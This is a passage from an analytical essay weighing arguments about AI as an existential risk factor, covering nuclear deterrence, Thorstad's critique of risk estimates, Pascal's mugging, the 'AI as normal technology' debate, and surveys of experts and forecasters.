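A risk factor makes other disasters more likely or more severe without being a disaster itself. Poor diet, for example, is a risk factor for heart disease. AI could be a risk factor for several existential risks at once, even if nobody called the result an AI catastrophe.

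War is the clearest case. 80,000 Hours estimates a 1 in 3 chance of a war between great powers before 2050. If 1 per cent of such wars led to an existential catastrophe, the total risk from this source would be about 0.33 per cent. If AI raised the chance of war to 40 per cent and doubled the chance that such a war led to an existential catastrophe, the total risk would more than double, to 0.8 per cent, although historians would blame the war on Taiwan or some other dispute.

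Martin divides the route from a new weapon to the end of civilisation into five steps: AI becomes capable of helping to create the weapon, somebody builds it, a war starts, the war escalates, and civilisation doesn't survive. Small increases in the likelihood of these steps multiply, so if AI made each of the last three 25 per cent more likely, the overall risk would nearly double.

The technology could upset nuclear deterrence even if it doesn't work. 80,000 Hours cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, which found that a state's belief that its rival has new nuclear capabilities can be enough to do this. A government that wrongly thinks AI has revealed where its submarines are may put its missiles on higher alert.

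AI can also reduce these risks. Better disease surveillance would help contain an epidemic from any source, more accurate sensors might prevent false alarms, and AI might help governments check that rivals are keeping an agreement. Nobody knows whether the overall effect is good or bad, and there are few ways to measure it. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three indicators taken from models of animal populations and ecosystems. Alvin Moon worked on both this paper and RAND's extinction study.

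The term "risk factor" is easy to apply too broadly, because almost anything that strains society could count as one. A recession slightly raises the risk of war, but few people would list recessions among the existential risks. Calling AI a risk factor is informative only if somebody can say which risk it raises, by what route, and roughly how much. AI's influence on nuclear decisions meets the first two conditions, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it raises the risk.

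### Thorstad's case that the risks are exaggerated

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued for several years that people who work on existential risk greatly overestimate it. In the online essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad examines the evidence for well-known estimates, such as Toby Ord's 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century. Thorstad finds that such figures often come with only a brief argument, mostly about the pace of technological progress, and without a detailed account of how extinction would happen.

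Thorstad also thinks such claims have a poor record. His main example is climate change. Some writers on existential risk took seriously the idea that it could end humanity, but closer study has found very little support for any route to extinction, even though the expected harm is terrible. To kill everyone with an engineered pandemic, an attacker would have to want to do so, have great skill, overcome vaccines and quarantine, and reach isolated communities. Someone who claims a 1 in 30 chance of this happening should provide strong evidence, and Thorstad argues that nobody has.

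Biologists have good reason not to publish detailed ways to cause a deadly pandemic, because an attacker could follow them. This explains why the public evidence is thin, but a sceptic can fairly answer that a secret argument gives outsiders little reason to change their minds. The need for secrecy also can't explain thin evidence in areas where publishing the details wouldn't help an attacker.

Weak arguments for a high probability of extinction don't show that the probability is tiny. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". RAND's team started out sceptical, looked for detailed routes to extinction, and found one that it could not exclude. Past pandemics are also a weaker guide to future risk if AI changes who can design a disease. None of this supports an estimate of 1 in 30, and Thorstad's criticism of that figure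 seems largely right. But the true probability could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and the available evidence gives little reason to favour one over the other.

Thorstad's best-known academic argument, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is that humanity would lose less by going extinct now if the risk of extinction is high and will stay high. Suppose each century of human history has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4v, and halving the risk for this century only raises that to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's worth of value. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the future is worth 99v, and halving this century's risk also adds 0.5v. Someone who expects the risk to stay high can't also claim that surviving this century secures an immense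 future, because a later disaster will probably end it fairly soon.

The usual answer is that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the risk fell from 20 per cent this century to 0.1 per cent afterwards, halving this century's risk would add about 100v. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but doubts that the risk will fall by orders of magnitude and stay low for a very long time, as the argument requires.

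This complicates some warnings about AI misuse. If AI permanently puts the means of mass killing within everyone's reach, the risk stays high in every later century, and under Thorstad's model, preventing one attack saves much less than it seems to. Preventing the spread of those means would be worth far more, because it would lower the risk in all later centuries.

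## Whether unprecedented scenarios deserve serious weight

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and most accounts of how one might are rough sketches. Someone can accept the evidence on false alarms, pathogens and persuasion and still think it is a poor basis for policy.

### No precedent and no recipe

Disaster scenarios are easy to invent, and each added detail makes them more vivid but less likely. A scenario with five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, comes true about 3 per cent of the time. Predictions of doom also have a poor record. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that he grew up with fears of overpopulation, acid rain and nuclear war, and later noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true. Nielsen came to see a kind of hubris in pessimism, because people easily confuse "I don't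 know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

Nielsen still believes that AI far more intelligent than humans could end humanity, but thinks nobody should expect a conclusive argument for or against this, partly because the most convincing argument would be a detailed recipe for extinction, and publishing it would create the danger. Investors complain that worried people never explain exactly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

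Strong arguments that a disaster is coming also tend to make people act to prevent it. If somebody in the early 1940s had found convincing proof that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. The hole in the ozone layer stopped being a disaster in the making largely because governments believed the warnings and signed the Montreal Protocol. Some predicted disasters that never happened were therefore false alarms and others were prevented, and it can be hard to tell which is which.

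Nielsen's remaining reason for the lack of detail is that nobody can spell out a plan that only a superhuman mind could devise. This applies less to mistakes and misuse, which don't require such a mind. There is also little need for secrecy outside biology, so critics are entitled to ask for details.

Many parts of these scenarios have already happened. Computers have reported missile attacks that were not happening, a chatbot's error has set military planning in motion, and a wealthy cult has tried to kill on a huge scale. The complete chain from an AI error to a catastrophe has no precedent, but engineers often have to judge such chains from their parts. In 1975, before any large commercial reactor had melted down, an American government study used the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate that a meltdown would happen about once in 20,000 years of running a reactor. Meltdowns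 have since been several times more frequent, so the estimate was too optimistic, but the method still gave a usable warning about an unprecedented accident.

### Could there be an easy way to destroy the world?

Setting AI aside, Nielsen asks whether an all-knowing oracle could give a bright teenager a simple recipe for destroying the world with $10,000 and a month's work. Nobody knows the answer, which depends on physics and existing technology. Nielsen found that people's intuitions vary widely and seem to influence what they think about AI.

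Such a process may be possible even if it has never happened by chance. Nielsen discusses this in the case of ice-nine, Vonnegut's fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules in the oceans have already formed an enormous number of arrangements, so ice-nine is unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. But an arrangement need not be very complicated to be too improbable to have ever formed by chance, and somebody might still design it. Evolution once produced something slightly similar when bacteria began to release large amounts of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

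If people gain access to very powerful AI, they can hope that no such recipe exists, that AI can't find it, that safeguards will keep people from getting it, or that nobody who gets it will be willing and able to use it. A catastrophe of this kind happens only if all four hopes fail. Suppose somebody thinks each hope has a 90 per cent chance of holding even if the others have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 per cent. If each has only a 50 per cent chance, the result is about 6 per cent, over 600 times as high. Sensible people could easily differ that much on each hope, because there is so little evidence about any of them.

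### Pascal's mugging

Even a very small probability can seem to justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom later retold. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward worth far more. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger raises the promised reward until one quadrillionth of it is worth more than the wallet.

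Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about why. He could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but he would then ignore a large risk that someone had divided into many tiny ones. He could limit how much any outcome matters, though it's hard to say where to set the limit. Or he could reply that larger promises are harder to believe. This last answer seems the most natural, but it works only if the probability that a promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises.

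Some arguments about existential risk resemble Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a cautious estimate of 10 million billion future lives on Earth. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million expected lives. No one could measure so small a reduction, and with so many future lives at stake, almost any guess at its size would make the effort look worthwhile.

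The same calculation gives a smaller number if it counts only people alive today. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people, this saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives. If the programme costs $1 billion, that is $1,250 per expected life saved, which is extremely cheap. But if the 0.01 figure was made up, the estimates of lives saved and cost per life have no basis either.

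The available evidence does not show whether the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic is nearer one in 1,000 or one in a million. If it is one in 1,000, a $1 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800,000 expected lives, at $1,250 each. If it is one in a million, the same programme would save 800 expected lives, at $1.25 million each. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the programme would meet their usual standard in both cases. If the risk were one in a billion, the programme would save less than one expected life and clearly fall short of that standard.

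So such a programme can be justified despite great uncertainty, even without considering future generations. But there must be some reason to think that the risk isn't as low as one in a billion and that the programme would reduce it. A badly designed programme might even increase the risk, for instance by slowing work on vaccines. Much of the case for safeguards doesn't depend on extinction, since preventing a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people would be enough to justify them.

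*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth only about once every half a million years, yet Congress asked NASA in 1998 to find at least 90 per cent of such asteroids near the Earth, which it has since done. Astronomers can estimate how often these asteroids hit from craters and telescope surveys, but there is no record like the craters from which to estimate AI risks.

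### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential case against treating AI as an exceptional danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also think people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic new policies. They recommend reducing uncertainty about the risks and making society more resilient to them.

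Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and updated this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that build ever better successors. He compares AI with electricity. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the new source of power.

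Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

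They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions would have serious drawbacks and wouldn't work for long. AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen defences, and their main example is software that automatically finds security flaws. It has outperformed humans for years and is freely available to criminals, but defenders have used it too, often with better access to the systems they were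 testing. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps.

The computer security example is encouraging, but the defenders learned from attacks they survived. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Resilience would also help in a pandemic, since doctors can contain an outbreak after it starts. It can do very little about a mistaken nuclear launch, which defences have to prevent beforehand.

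Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. A critic can fairly argue that restricting dangerous models for six months is worthwhile if governments use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### How well the claim fits 2026

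The economic evidence so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026, economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way.

Individual use has spread much faster. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. METR's tests show that AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. Narayanan doesn't dispute that capabilities are improving quickly, but says reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognising one's own errors, rose by only five or ten percentage points in about two years.

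Low reliability should slow adoption, because sensible organisations will not give important work to an erratic system. But it also makes mistakes more likely wherever people adopt the system anyway. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo could do so without any reorganisation of the Pentagon. Narayanan says that an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being suitable for high-stakes work. In the ship case, people used a chatbot for high-stakes work but kept humans in charge, as Narayanan's view would suggest. They still nearly boarded the vessel. Slow institutional change therefore limits AI's effect on the economy much more than it limits the damage from a single bad answer.

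*AI is not normal technology* argues that the framework's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but signing a petition or donating part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests. These results make the prediction look less likely to hold, but they don't refute it.

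AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it even if its goals differ from theirs. Most of this dispute concerns superintelligence. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on all six claims and still worry about false alarms and engineered viruses, which are dangerous even if AI is a normal technology.

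### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price a car policy because they have records of millions of accidents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past cases to count nor a tested theory from which to calculate a probability. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, they argue, and a percentage makes that judgement look more scientific than it is. They add that governments have to set priorities, and give little attention to possibilities such as an alien invasion.

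This seems right about precise figures. Nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent over one of 2 per cent, and a government that banned a technology because of the difference would be acting on very little evidence. Nielsen also distrusts the phrase "probability of doom", because people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices didn't affect the outcome.

But if the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is large, they can't show that it is negligible either. A government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk. The comparison with aliens fails too, because there have been several recorded near misses with nuclear warning systems and none with aliens.

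Officials can avoid much of the problem by asking how high the risk would have to be for a measure to make sense. Calling back to check that a minister's call is real takes a few minutes and would be worth doing at almost any level of risk. Banning downloadable models would take useful tools away from millions of people, so it requires much stronger evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want a stronger justification for measures that act before harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass the normal democratic process.

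### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The journal *Nature* soon published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it could not rule out a catastrophe.

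The objection has a reasonable basis, since newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. People already suffer from biased decisions, fraud and fake pornography made with AI, and many of them have little political influence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different consequences of AI.

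The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

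In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably chance as well, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

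These experiments show how a few headlines affect ordinary readers, but the critics are often more concerned with funding and legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test that argument by comparing how much parliamentary time and research money each kind of risk received before and after the 2023 statement.

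For mistakes and misuse, preventing a catastrophe often takes the same work as preventing smaller harms. A rule that intelligence reports must mark which claims came from an AI system could prevent a war, but it could also prevent a strike on a school. Better epidemic surveillance also helps with ordinary outbreaks every winter. The two goals compete more for attention when a measure is useful only against a catastrophe that may never happen.

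### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Critics also suspect that AI companies gain from these warnings. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which can attract investors. The warnings may also lead to strict rules, which can hurt small competitors more than large companies with many lawyers. It is odd for an executive to warn that a technology could cause extinction while racing to build it.

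A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. The scientists who warned about nuclear winter had no product to sell, and some of their estimates may still have been too high. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters, which is evidence against the theory that companies promote fear to get regulation. Self-interest could still explain their behavior, since companies may prefer general warnings to specific duties.

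Evidence that only a company can check deserves less weight. This affects the biological evidence most, because much of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. It hardly affects the nuclear evidence, which comes mainly from military history and independent researchers.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys of informed people give very different probabilities, partly because they ask about very different events.

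| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Human-level AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
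| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI risk experts in a 2025 survey | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21% |

The last row comes from the most detailed recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, they estimated severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

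The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

The study's alarming figures are not estimates of existential risk, because its definition of a catastrophe is broad enough to include events like Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but did not threaten humanity's future. The figures also can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks overlap and they did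 not ask about the total.

The experts may also be more worried than most. Some volunteered for the study, and all rated the risks they had chosen to work on. They also had no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments whose participants put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. But those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed around 800 million people or more, so both sets of figures could be reasonable.

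Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. But people who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so the check gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates.

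### Why informed people disagree

In 2023 the institute also had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, debate for eight weeks. Neither group's estimates changed much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

*Why They Disagree* looked for the source of such disagreements in the Lex Fridman podcast, where guests spoke freely instead of answering a set question. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, and 26 per cent over forecasts. Only 19 per cent were over present facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises.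 Another 11 per cent were over values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the language models may have misread some arguments. Experts can also disagree about what the subject is. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that it is impossible. Another said the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, and a third said current methods would never lead to general AI.

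If most of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, evidence should be able to reduce it. Nielsen points out that the evidence forced physicists to accept time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, whereas people in the debate over AI seldom change their minds about anything important. Few experiments could settle whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but questions about mistakes and misuse are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether a new model helps novices in a laboratory, or whether officers in an exercise notice a false report, and both sides could write down beforehand which results would change their minds.
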